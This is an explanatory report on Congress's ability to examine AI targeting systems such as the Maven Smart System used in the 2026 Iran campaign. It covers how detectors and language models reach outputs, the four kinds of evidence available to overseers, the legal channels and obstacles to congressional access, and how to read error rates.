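# Whether Congress can examine the internal reasoning of AI targeting systems, or only their outputs and error rates

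## AI targeting systems and the four kinds of evidence about them

An AI targeting system is software that uses machine learning to detect, identify, rank or recommend targets for military attack, whether or not a person approves the strike. The United States military's main one is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics company Palantir builds for the Department of Defense. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. By 2026 commanders were using the system to help find and strike thousands of targets in Iran.

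Congress funds AI targeting systems and oversees the department that uses them. When a system marks a building as a military target, a legislator may want to know whether the mark was right and why the system produced it. The answer to the second question lies in the system's internal reasoning, which is the computation that turns an input into a recommendation, rather than any explanation a person or program gives afterwards. Whether Congress can examine that computation, or only outputs and error rates, depends partly on the law and partly on what anyone, even with full access, can currently find out.

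### From sensor to strike

The fullest public description of the platform is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose analysts worked from Pentagon demonstrations, published interviews and unpublished Palantir documentation. Together with press reporting it gives roughly this sequence:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and other sensors collect data, and the platform brings the feeds together on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, list cell phone locations and social media analysis among the sources that Maven has come to cover.
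2. Image detectors search the video and stills, label possible targets and draw a yellow box around each on the user's screen.
3. An analyst reviews the labels and confirms or rejects them.
4. Software combines the detections with other intelligence and proposes targets. Before the Iran campaign, Maven working with the language model Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources whose account appears in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).
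5. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit a chosen target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. A commander approves, a user sends the order from the same screen, and sensor feeds show the result.

People check the labels, choose among the weapons and approve the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on this human role when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sits on top of existing software and is not connected to anything that can fire a weapon.

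Both statements can be true even if software does much of the work. By the time a commander decides, programs may have found, labeled and located the object and ranked it above other candidates. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. A person's approval is weak evidence of why that building, rather than the one across the road, was on the screen.

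### The scale of use in 2026

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. In its first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. O'Connor gives the same total for the one-month mark. That is about 340 targets a day over 38 days, or about 430 a day over 30. Either way, the pace is within the 300 to 500 a day that CSIS gave for the campaign after its third week, as cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

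These are counts of targets that the platform *helped* the military strike. They don't show three numbers an overseer would want: how many of the 13,000 a model proposed, how many a human analyst nominated and only processed through Maven, and how many candidates people rejected.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a CBS interview that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it is accurate, that person spends about 14 seconds on each strike, though other people may spend longer on review. A second Pentagon official quoted by Harper said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September.

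The most formal statement about these systems is a declaration by Stanley, which the Justice Department filed in June 2026 when it asked a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit. The suit concerns gas turbines at a power plant that supplies xAI, the company behind the language model Grok. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the declaration as sworn. Stanley stated that forces had deployed "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours," and he praised the efficiency that a government version of Grok had made possible. According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he also stated that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text) each day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, which he converted to up to six million pages.

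eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that Stanley credited Maven, which includes Grok as one component, with enabling the 2,000 targets. He didn't say what Grok did in combat missions. The article's headline is less careful than its text, and some coverage claimed that Grok had directed 2,000 strikes.

It isn't clear which language model was used. Multiple sources told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets in the Iran war. CSIS names Anthropic as the supplier for Maven's language-model functions up to the time of its writing. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Stanley said in mid-March it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. Claude and Grok may have run side by side in the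 first four days, but none of these accounts links either model to any particular target.

The models used in Maven have since changed. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the department had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's refusal to permit mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Congress would therefore need to specify a date when asking about "the model in Maven."

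### How a detector and a language model produce an output

Maven contains two kinds of model that work quite differently and fail quite differently.

An image detector receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It multiplies and adds those numbers through many successive layers, and at the end it proposes boxes, each with a label ("truck," "launcher") and a score. In a common design the last layer produces a raw total *z* for each label, and a standard formula squeezes that total into the range from 0 to 1:

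score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The software then compares the score with a threshold that somebody has chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, an object that scores 0.62 gets a yellow box and an object that scores 0.44 gets nothing. Raise the threshold to 0.7 and the first object loses its box too, although the model hasn't changed at all. So a detection is the joint product of a model and a setting, and an overseer needs to know both. (Nor does a score of 0.8 mean that the label is right 80 percent of the time. It means that only if testers have checked the scores against known answers and found that they line up.)

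A language model such as Claude or Grok splits its input text into tokens. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Each pick can be affected by anything the operator or the surrounding software has supplied, such as the question, intelligence reports or a list of detections. Sources told the BBC that data from the satellite images and drone video that analysts review in Maven went on to Claude and other language models. These models helped identify potential targets, and the technology also helped prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. A former technology chief of the Maven program has said that language models can also take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time.

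The output here is prose, usually without a single score to compare with a threshold. The same input can produce a different recommendation on a second run because the software often picks among likely tokens partly at random. Prose can also contain errors that a yellow box can't, such as a citation to an intelligence report that doesn't exist. When the text includes the word "because" followed by a reason, the model has generated both token by token, like the rest of the text.

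Mistakes can also pass from one kind of model to the other. If a detector labels a warehouse as a barracks and the platform sends only that label to the language model, the language model has no image to check it against.

### One building, three possible reasons

In a hypothetical case, a targeting system marks a building as military. Did it do so because of the building's appearance, old map data, or what stood beside it?

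Perhaps the building is long and low, with a wall around it, like many barracks. Perhaps a database still lists it as army property, years after the army moved out. Or perhaps military trucks were parked in the next lot when the satellite passed over. The answer matters well beyond this one building. A stale database entry misleads the system about one address, and somebody can correct it in a minute. A detector that has learned to treat nearby trucks as a sign of a military building will repeat the mistake in every town where soldiers park, and the fix is new training data. (The case is hypothetical, but the worry is not: press reports attribute the strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran campaign, partly to outdated intelligence.)

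The three reasons also arise in different parts of the system. A detector that receives only pixels can't have used an old map. If map data was the reason, it came in through a database lookup, a language model's prompt or a human analyst. Appearance and surroundings both reach the detector through the same picture, so telling them apart requires examining how the detector used that picture.

To see what that involves, take a model far simpler than any real one. It has three yes-or-no inputs, each worth 1 or 0: *A*, the building looks like a barracks; *M*, the map lists it as military; *N*, military vehicles stand next to it. It computes

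z = 1·A + 3·M + 1.5·N − 2

and turns *z* into a score with the formula above. The numbers 1, 3, 1.5 and −2 are the model's *weights*. The model learned them in training, and they stay the same for every building. The numbers that it computes from them for one particular building are its *activations*.

If the building looks like a barracks, the map lists it as military, and no vehicles are nearby, then *z* is 2 and the score is 0.88, well over a threshold of 0.5. Without the barracks-like appearance, the score falls only to 0.73, so the system still marks the building. With the barracks-like appearance but without the map entry, the score falls to 0.27, and the system no longer marks it. The mark therefore depends on the old map's entry, and anyone who has the four weights can work that out on paper.

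Even in this toy example, a demand for the reason behind a mark may have no answer, because there may be no single reason. If trucks are also parked next door, the score rises to 0.97. Deleting any one of the three inputs then no longer removes the mark, since the score is still 0.62 without the map entry.

Real models are harder to interpret than the toy, mainly because the toy's inputs have names. A detector starts from pixels, and none of its weights is labeled "looks like a barracks" or "trucks nearby." A typical detector has tens of millions of weights, and the larger published language models have hundreds of billions. A concept like "barracks-like" is usually represented by a pattern across many activations, and each activation is usually part of many patterns. An overseer who received every weight, and every activation from the moment the system marked the building, would have a complete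 record of the arithmetic but still not know which of the three reasons led the system to mark it.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, described a figurative black box when discussing AI planning tools. That description is fair for an operator. Someone who holds the model's weights can examine its internals, but they are hard to interpret because nothing in them is labeled.

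### Four kinds of evidence

An overseer trying to settle the question about the building could ask for outputs and error rates, records of the decision, explanations, or access to the model's internals.

Outputs and error rates are the easiest evidence to put in a report to Congress. Testers run the system on cases where they already know the right answer and calculate its error rate, the share of cases of a stated kind that it gets wrong. They need only *black-box access*, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. They might find that the system wrongly marks 4 percent of civilian buildings as military. That rate is useful, but it doesn't show why the system marked a particular building. Testers can learn somewhat more about the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as editing the trucks out of an image and running the detector again.

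Records provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version, outputs and human actions led to a decision. A good log for the building would contain the image, the database entry and its date, the detector's score and threshold, any text that a language model wrote, the name of the person who approved the strike, and how long that person took. It could rule out the old map as a cause by showing that no map entry was part of the process. If the entry was there, the log would show only that the system had it available, not whether it made any difference. Gary Corn, a former legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Records can help a great deal with that question, since it is mainly about what people knew and did.

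An explanation is an account of why the system produced an output, generated by the system or by a tool attached to it. For a detector, this may be a heat map, a colored overlay that marks the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. For a language model, it is usually written reasoning. Explanations appeal to overseers because non-specialists can read them, but they raise a problem that bare outputs don't. The problem is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the output.

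An explanation's faithfulness is separate from its plausibility and from whether it is true of the world. In the toy model, suppose an attached tool explained the mark on the building with no trucks beside it by printing, "Marked as military because the structure resembles a barracks." The building does resemble a barracks, and an experienced analyst might find the explanation plausible. But the model still marks the building when the resemblance is removed and stops marking it when the map entry is removed, so the explanation is unfaithful. To discover this, someone has to change the supposed cause and check whether the output changes too, because reading the explanation more carefully would not reveal it.

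The fourth kind of evidence comes from inside the model, meaning its weights and activations together with the means to experiment on them. Researchers call the ability to both read and alter these numbers *white-box access*. Altering them matters as much as reading them, since it lets researchers do to a real model something like what setting *M* to zero did to the toy. Of the four kinds, this evidence bears most directly on internal reasoning, but it also has the most demanding requirements: the exact version of the model, the original input, secure computers to run them on, and specialists whose interpretation must then pass the same test of faithfulness as any other explanation. Somebody in government must also be able to get access to the model. Toh and Ayoub write that basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how well they work, are often hidden from Congress. Because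 many of the systems are proprietary, Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor their performance.

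## How Congress obtains information about military AI

The US Constitution doesn't expressly give Congress a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that the power to make laws includes a power to gather information, by compulsion if necessary. The House and the Senate delegate that power to their committees, and an individual member can't exercise it alone. A legislator who wants to know why Maven marked a particular building therefore has to go through one of several channels, and the Pentagon is legally required to answer in only some of them.

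### Hearings, subpoenas, reports and money

A committee's chair chooses the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses. The resulting testimony is a weak source on technical questions. Although lying to a committee is a crime, officials can legally answer a specific question with a general assurance.

A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents. A committee issues one by majority vote, or its chair issues one alone if the committee has delegated that authority. A subpoena can obtain only information that already exists. If the Pentagon never measured how often its detector marks civilian buildings as military, a committee couldn't get that error rate by subpoena, because a subpoena can't require anyone to run the test.

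Subpoenas are also hard to enforce. IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas* describes two ways to punish someone who defies one. The House or Senate can refer a contempt finding to the Justice Department for prosecution, or have its own sergeant-at-arms arrest the person, a power called inherent contempt. But the Justice Department answers to the president, and since 1984 it has held that it won't prosecute officials who withhold information because the president claimed executive privilege. Neither chamber has used inherent contempt since the 1930s. That leaves lawsuits, which are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but didn't hear from him until June 2021, after the president he had served left office.

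A law can go further than a subpoena because it can require the department to run tests it has never run, calculate the error rates and send them to named committees by a fixed date. Most reporting requirements for the military go into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. The president has to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber has to override his veto.

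Even then, the department may not comply. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had begun to shut down a program to reduce civilian harm that the law required it to keep, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary at a hearing that week, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," but no automatic penalty followed.

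Congress can respond to that kind of refusal by withholding money. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. A travel budget is small compared with the cost of a war, but withholding it has one advantage over a lawsuit, which is that the department goes without the money while the two sides argue.

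Much of what committees learn about current operations comes from classified briefings. The department chooses the briefer, the content of the slides and how fully to answer questions, and members usually leave without documents. A briefer can quote an error rate or describe a decision log, but members at the briefing have no way to check either.

### Letters, and why the minority can't compel an answer

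A letter is only a request, but when a committee chair signs it, the recipient knows that a subpoena may follow. Members of the minority party don't have the votes to authorize one. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, relied on this in November 2026 when he wrote to the senior Democrats on several committees. *New Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes him as telling them that their demands "do not reflect a request of the House, Senate, or a committee." Representative Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, replied that Congress's authority comes from the Constitution and not from White House permission. The Constitution gives that authority to Congress, however, and not to Garcia personally.

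Under a 1928 law, any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, can request information within the committee's jurisdiction, and the agency "shall submit" it. The minority can therefore make a request without the majority's support. Whether a court would enforce the law is unsettled. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue under it, and the Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but the members dropped their suit in 2023 and the Court then vacated the ruling. The law covers only executive agencies, so it would be of little use for questions to the president.

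### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates federal agencies for Congress, and any member may request an audit. In September 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal requested one on secrecy language in federal subpoenas, according to Mondaq's *Congressional Letter Puts Spotlight On Unenforceable Secrecy Demands In Federal Subpoenas*. GAO gives first priority to work required by law, then to requests from committee leaders, then to requests from other members. A committee's senior minority member has the same priority as its chair, so being in the minority is a relatively small disadvantage when requesting an audit.

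Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) access to agency information. Every agency must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information he or she requires about its activities, and GAO may inspect the agency's records to get it. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General sends its head a written request, and the agency has 20 days to respond. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president and Congress and, after 20 more days, sue in federal court.

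The same section blocks the lawsuit in three situations:

- The records relate to activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the records from disclosure to GAO.
- The president or the White House budget director certifies that the records fall under the public-records exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

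The intelligence exception matters most for AI targeting because Maven runs on intelligence feeds. A president could plausibly designate the feeds as an intelligence activity and, less plausibly, the whole process of finding targets. It would be much harder to designate a contractor's test report on an image detector that way. GAO's position is therefore strongest for error rates measured before deployment and weakest for the records of a particular strike.

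GAO has rarely sued to obtain records. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General lacked standing. Congress responded in 2017 with a law confirming GAO's right to sue.

For most negotiated defense contracts, GAO may examine contractor records that directly pertain to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court read similar language narrowly and barred GAO from examining a drug company's research and marketing costs under fixed-price contracts. The case concerned accounts rather than software, but it casts doubt on whether GAO could use this power to demand a language model that a company trained at its own expense and licensed to the Pentagon.

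### The inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from the inside and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors general have broader access rights than GAO. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the Pentagon's inspector general may see any record available to the department and may subpoena documents and data from private companies. The office can also subpoena testimony from people who are not federal employees. In principle, it could demand decision logs from Central Command, and test results or even model weights from Palantir and its suppliers.

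But the same act lets the defense secretary stop an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An inquiry into why Maven proposed a target would involve at least two of those categories. If the secretary does so, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has 30 days to give reasons, so Congress would at least learn that the inquiry had been blocked. The Director of National Intelligence holds a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies.

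The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. The office can still embarrass the department, as it did with its May 2026 report on civilian harm, but no member of Congress can order it to open a case.

### Classification, restricted briefings, privilege and trade secrets

**Classification** doesn't legally bar Congress from seeing any information. Members have access by virtue of their office and need no security clearance. Their staff need one, and everyone has to show a "need to know," which in practice the agency holding the information decides. These restrictions affect some kinds of evidence more than others. A department can give a single error rate in a public hearing if it wants to, but the log of one strike may contain satellite images and intercepts that reveal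 what American sensors can do. A member who has access to that log can't simply hand it to a university specialist for a second opinion.

**Restricted briefings** reach even fewer members. The Pentagon puts its most sensitive work into special access programs, and by law it reports on these to the defense committees. The defense secretary can waive the ordinary reporting for a program and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. For covert action by the intelligence agencies, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. That rule wouldn't cover the strikes in an open military campaign such as Epic Fury, which isn't legally covert action, but it could cover some of the intelligence behind a target. A chair who receives a restricted briefing often can't discuss it with the staff who would know what to ask next.

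**Executive privilege** is the president's claim to keep deliberations confidential. AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) describes the protection as "far from absolute," and the Supreme Court said much the same in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The claim is strongest for advice given to the president and weaker for facts held lower in an agency. A detector's score of 0.62 isn't advice in the usual sense. A language model's ranked list of targets with reasons attached looks more like a staff memo, and an administration could argue that it belongs to the commander's deliberations. Written explanations may therefore be the easiest records to withhold, although they are also the easiest for overseers to read.

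Trade secrecy is a weak legal ground for withholding information from Congress. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, but in 1976 a federal appeals court declined to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee gas-reserve figures that Ashland Oil considered secret. The bigger problem is that the Pentagon may not have a model's weights. If it licensed the model without obtaining them, a committee has to seek them from the company.

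### What Congress asked for in 2026

In the first days of the Iran campaign, the committee with the most direct responsibility knew little. Its chair, Republican Mike Rogers, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approved the strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." His Republican colleague Rob Wittman told the same outlet that a human is always in the loop. Smith said Congress needed much more information and promised to push for classified briefings. Secrecy law had nothing to do with the committee's lack of information. Rogers was best placed to issue a subpoena but didn't want the detail, and the members who wanted it lacked that power.

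Later in March, more than 120 House Democrats, led by Sara Jacobs, wrote to Hegseth after the strike on the school in Minab. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* prints their questions. They asked what role AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and whether and when a human reviewed its work. They also asked whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. All of these are requests for records or an official's summary of them, and a good decision log would contain most of the answers. The answers would not provide an error rate, and the members did not ask why a model would have favored the school over another building.

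The public answers stayed general. Lyngaas reported that Hegseth assured senators that humans make the decisions. That could be true whether Maven proposed the school as a target or had nothing to do with it.

In September, senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access, according to Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*. The three are the senior Democrats on, respectively, the Intelligence Committee, the Armed Services Committee and the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. They wanted inquiries into the Minab strike and into an aborted ship interdiction that press reports linked to an AI-generated error in an intelligence product.

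The law already grants the requested access, but these two officials can shut an inquiry down, so a promise of unrestricted access would amount to a promise not to use that power. The senators relied on "public reports" for both incidents. They may also have heard about them in classified briefings, which they couldn't have cited in a public letter, but there is no sign that the department had settled the matter for them.

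The senators mainly sought records. They also asked investigators to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, which is the closest any of the year's requests came to error rates. But calculating an error rate requires the total number of targets the AI proposed, as well as a list of failures. Ten failures among 100 AI-proposed targets would be a very different finding from ten among 13,000.

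The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on September 16. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists accountability and civilian protection among its concerns. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission has no legislative jurisdiction and relies on voluntary witnesses. It gathered opinions about AI targeting in general, which are useful for writing laws but provide none of the four kinds of evidence about a particular system. Decision records would help test the witnesses' concern.

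In October, Garcia and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump himself. They had read press accounts of his asking Grok about the likely reaction in Venezuela to the capture of its president, and they cited the Minab strike and the misidentified ship as further examples of AI misuse. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* lists what they wanted covered in a closed-door briefing by November 11:

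- the rules for retaining what people type into AI systems and what the systems return
- contracts with the vendors
- tools for detecting non-compliance, cybersecurity safeguards and controls on access to data
- past incidents with chatbots that had raised concerns

They argued that the president's prompts and the chatbot's answers are presidential records, which belong to the public under a 1978 law. Like the other letters, theirs sought records, but it also raised the more basic question of whether anyone is keeping them. If nobody saved the prompt, traceability is permanently lost. The vendor contracts might also show whether the government bought any right to inspect the models, although neither member appears to have asked for that information.

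### The contractor order of November 2026

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, the White House began to prepare. On November 16, Scharf told agencies to get approval from two White House offices before any employee agreed to appear before a committee. *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sheppard, predicts that this will slow oversight "to a snail's pace" and push committees toward private companies, which are easier to compel.

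Four days after the memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which covers federal contractors. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) describes its requirements. Contractors and subcontractors must immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any congressional request about their "communications or work with the executive branch." They must also obey instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has determined are privileged. Agencies must consider penalties for companies that don't comply, including cancelling their contracts and barring them from future ones. The order doesn't distinguish between a staff member's phone call, a letter and a subpoena, and it sets no deadline for the White House to finish its review.

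The order's duty to notify and its duty to withhold differ in scope. Suppose a committee asks Palantir for test results for Maven's image detector and for emails in which the Pentagon told the company what score threshold to use. Palantir would have to report both requests. The emails are communications, so the White House could tell Palantir to withhold them if it determined that they were privileged. The test results are better described as work, and the duty to withhold, as written, doesn't obviously cover them. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* adds that a company's technical materials don't become privileged just because the company works for the government. The same reasoning would apply to model weights. But the order has no procedure for a contractor to contest a determination, and a company that guesses wrong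 about what it must withhold may lose its contracts.

The order's stated rationale is that agencies will be "chilled" from sharing sensitive information with contractors if Congress can get it from those contractors. This concern has some merit in targeting, where a vendor's engineers may see live intelligence. But security rules already forbid contractors to give classified material to unauthorized people, so most of what the order adds concerns unclassified material, or committees that could lawfully receive classified material.

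The order doesn't and can't repeal any of Congress's powers. According to Crowell & Moring, it gives companies no express protection against a contempt charge, and people who receive congressional demands must appear to assert any rights they have. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Lawyers expect challenges over the procurement statute it rests on, Congress's subpoena power and contractors' free speech, according to National Law Review's *A Highwire Act*. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once but isn't self-executing. Much therefore depends on guidance from the White House budget office and on new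 contract clauses.

Employees are somewhat freer than their employers to give Congress information. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* notes that the order leaves whistleblower law in place. A defense contractor's employee may tell a member of Congress about gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial danger to public safety, and the employer may not retaliate. The protection doesn't extend to elements of the intelligence community, and it creates no right to disclose classified information. It also doesn't protect the company, which could still lose its contract for answering a committee without clearance.

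### What the change of majority alters

When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold the committee majorities. Mayer Brown lists Garcia as the likely chair of House Oversight and Raskin as the expected chair of House Judiciary. By custom, the senior Democrats on the other relevant committees would also become chairs. The committees can then subpoena answers to questions that went unanswered when sent as letters in 2026. A chair who wants to know how Maven works can hold hearings on it, call the inspector general to testify and question Palantir's executives under oath. Democrats will also control the first drafts of the NDAA and the defense budget, which can include reporting requirements and funding conditions.

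The president keeps his veto, though it is harder to use against an annual defense bill than a stand-alone one. He also keeps control of classification, privilege claims and the Justice Department. The rules on GAO and the inspectors general don't change. Litigation over a contested subpoena to the Pentagon could therefore last most of the two-year Congress. Contractors are easier to compel, because a company can't claim executive privilege in its own right and its executives have more to fear from contempt than a cabinet secretary does. This is presumably why the White House issued its order before the new chairs took office.

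The majority also doesn't decide what the chairs will ask for. Almost all of the 2026 requests sought records, and a subpoena repeating the same questions would bring in more records. If nobody has calculated the error rate a committee wants, the committee will need a new law, a GAO audit or a cooperative department to produce one. Nobody in Congress is publicly known to have demanded a model's weights in 2026.

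## What error rates can and cannot show

The Pentagon can release error rates more easily than the records that members of Congress requested in 2026, but the rates are easy to misunderstand. A detector that gets 95 percent of its test cases right can still be wrong about five of every six objects it marks as targets.

### The four outcomes of a detection test

Testers show the detector objects that they have already identified. Each object either is a target or isn't, and the detector either marks it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose there are 10,000 objects, only 100 of them real targets, and the detector marks 90 percent of the targets and 5 percent of everything else:

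| | Detector marks it | Detector doesn't mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Real target | 90 correct detections | 10 misses |
| Not a target | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections |

Testers can calculate three different rates from this table:

- detection rate = correct detections ÷ all real targets = 90 ÷ 100 = 90 percent
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all non-targets = 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5 percent
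- precision = correct detections ÷ all marks = 90 ÷ 585 = about 15 percent

A commander looking at a marked building mostly needs to know the precision, which is the chance that a marked object really is a target. In this example, 85 percent of the marks are wrong, although a "5 percent false-alarm rate" is easily misread to mean that only 5 percent are.

The gap comes from the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system looks at, which here is 1 percent. With a detection rate *D*, a false-alarm rate *F* and a base rate *B*,

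precision = D·B / (D·B + F·(1 − B))

If half of the objects were targets, the same detector would have a precision of 95 percent. Test sets often contain an unrealistically large share of targets, because testers can't measure a detection rate from only a few. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a city where one building in a hundred is military.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is even less useful. In the example it is 95 percent, but a program that never marked anything would score 99 percent.

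The rates also depend on the threshold. Suppose operators raise it, and the detector then marks 70 percent of the targets and 0.5 percent of everything else. It makes 70 correct detections and about 50 false alarms, so precision rises from 15 to 59 percent, but it misses 30 targets instead of 10. Whether this is better depends on what the targets are, because an undetected missile launcher can also kill people. A committee therefore needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that units actually used, plus an estimate of the base rate where they used it.

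### How much testing a claim needs

If a vendor reports that its system made no errors in a trial, the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases were tested. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the error rate at the value of *p* where this chance drops to 5 percent, which is about 3/n for large *n*. A run of 300 cases without an error therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of less than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

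Comparing two systems takes more cases. To tell an error rate *p₁* from an error rate *p₂*, testers need roughly this many cases for each system:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that does. For rates of 5 and 6 percent, the formula gives about 8,150 cases per system. That one-point difference means 99 more false alarms among the 9,900 non-targets in the example.

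Both formulas assume independent cases, but images from drone footage are rarely independent. Suppose a test uses 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 flights. Images from one flight have the same light, terrain and camera, so if the detector fails on one, it is more likely to fail on the next. The usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a flight. Even a mild correlation of 0.1 cuts the 3,000 images to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones. A test with no errors then supports an error rate below about 1.1 percent, rather than 0.1 percent.

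### Senator Slotkin's comparison with human operators

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed an error-rate test in her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The bill would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary could waive the prohibition for up to a year at a time. To do so, he would have to certify that the probability of a result "inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of "trained human operators performing equivalent functions under equivalent conditions." He would also have to send Congress results from realistic tests showing that the probabilities of misidentified targets and unintended actions are no higher than the human error rate.

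The test covers only those waivers, so it wouldn't apply to a Maven recommendation that a person approves. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill, as Just Security described it in July, keeps the prohibition but leaves out the waiver. The test is still worth examining because most of the year's other bills call for rigorous testing without naming a benchmark, and "at least as good as a person" is the one most people would think of.

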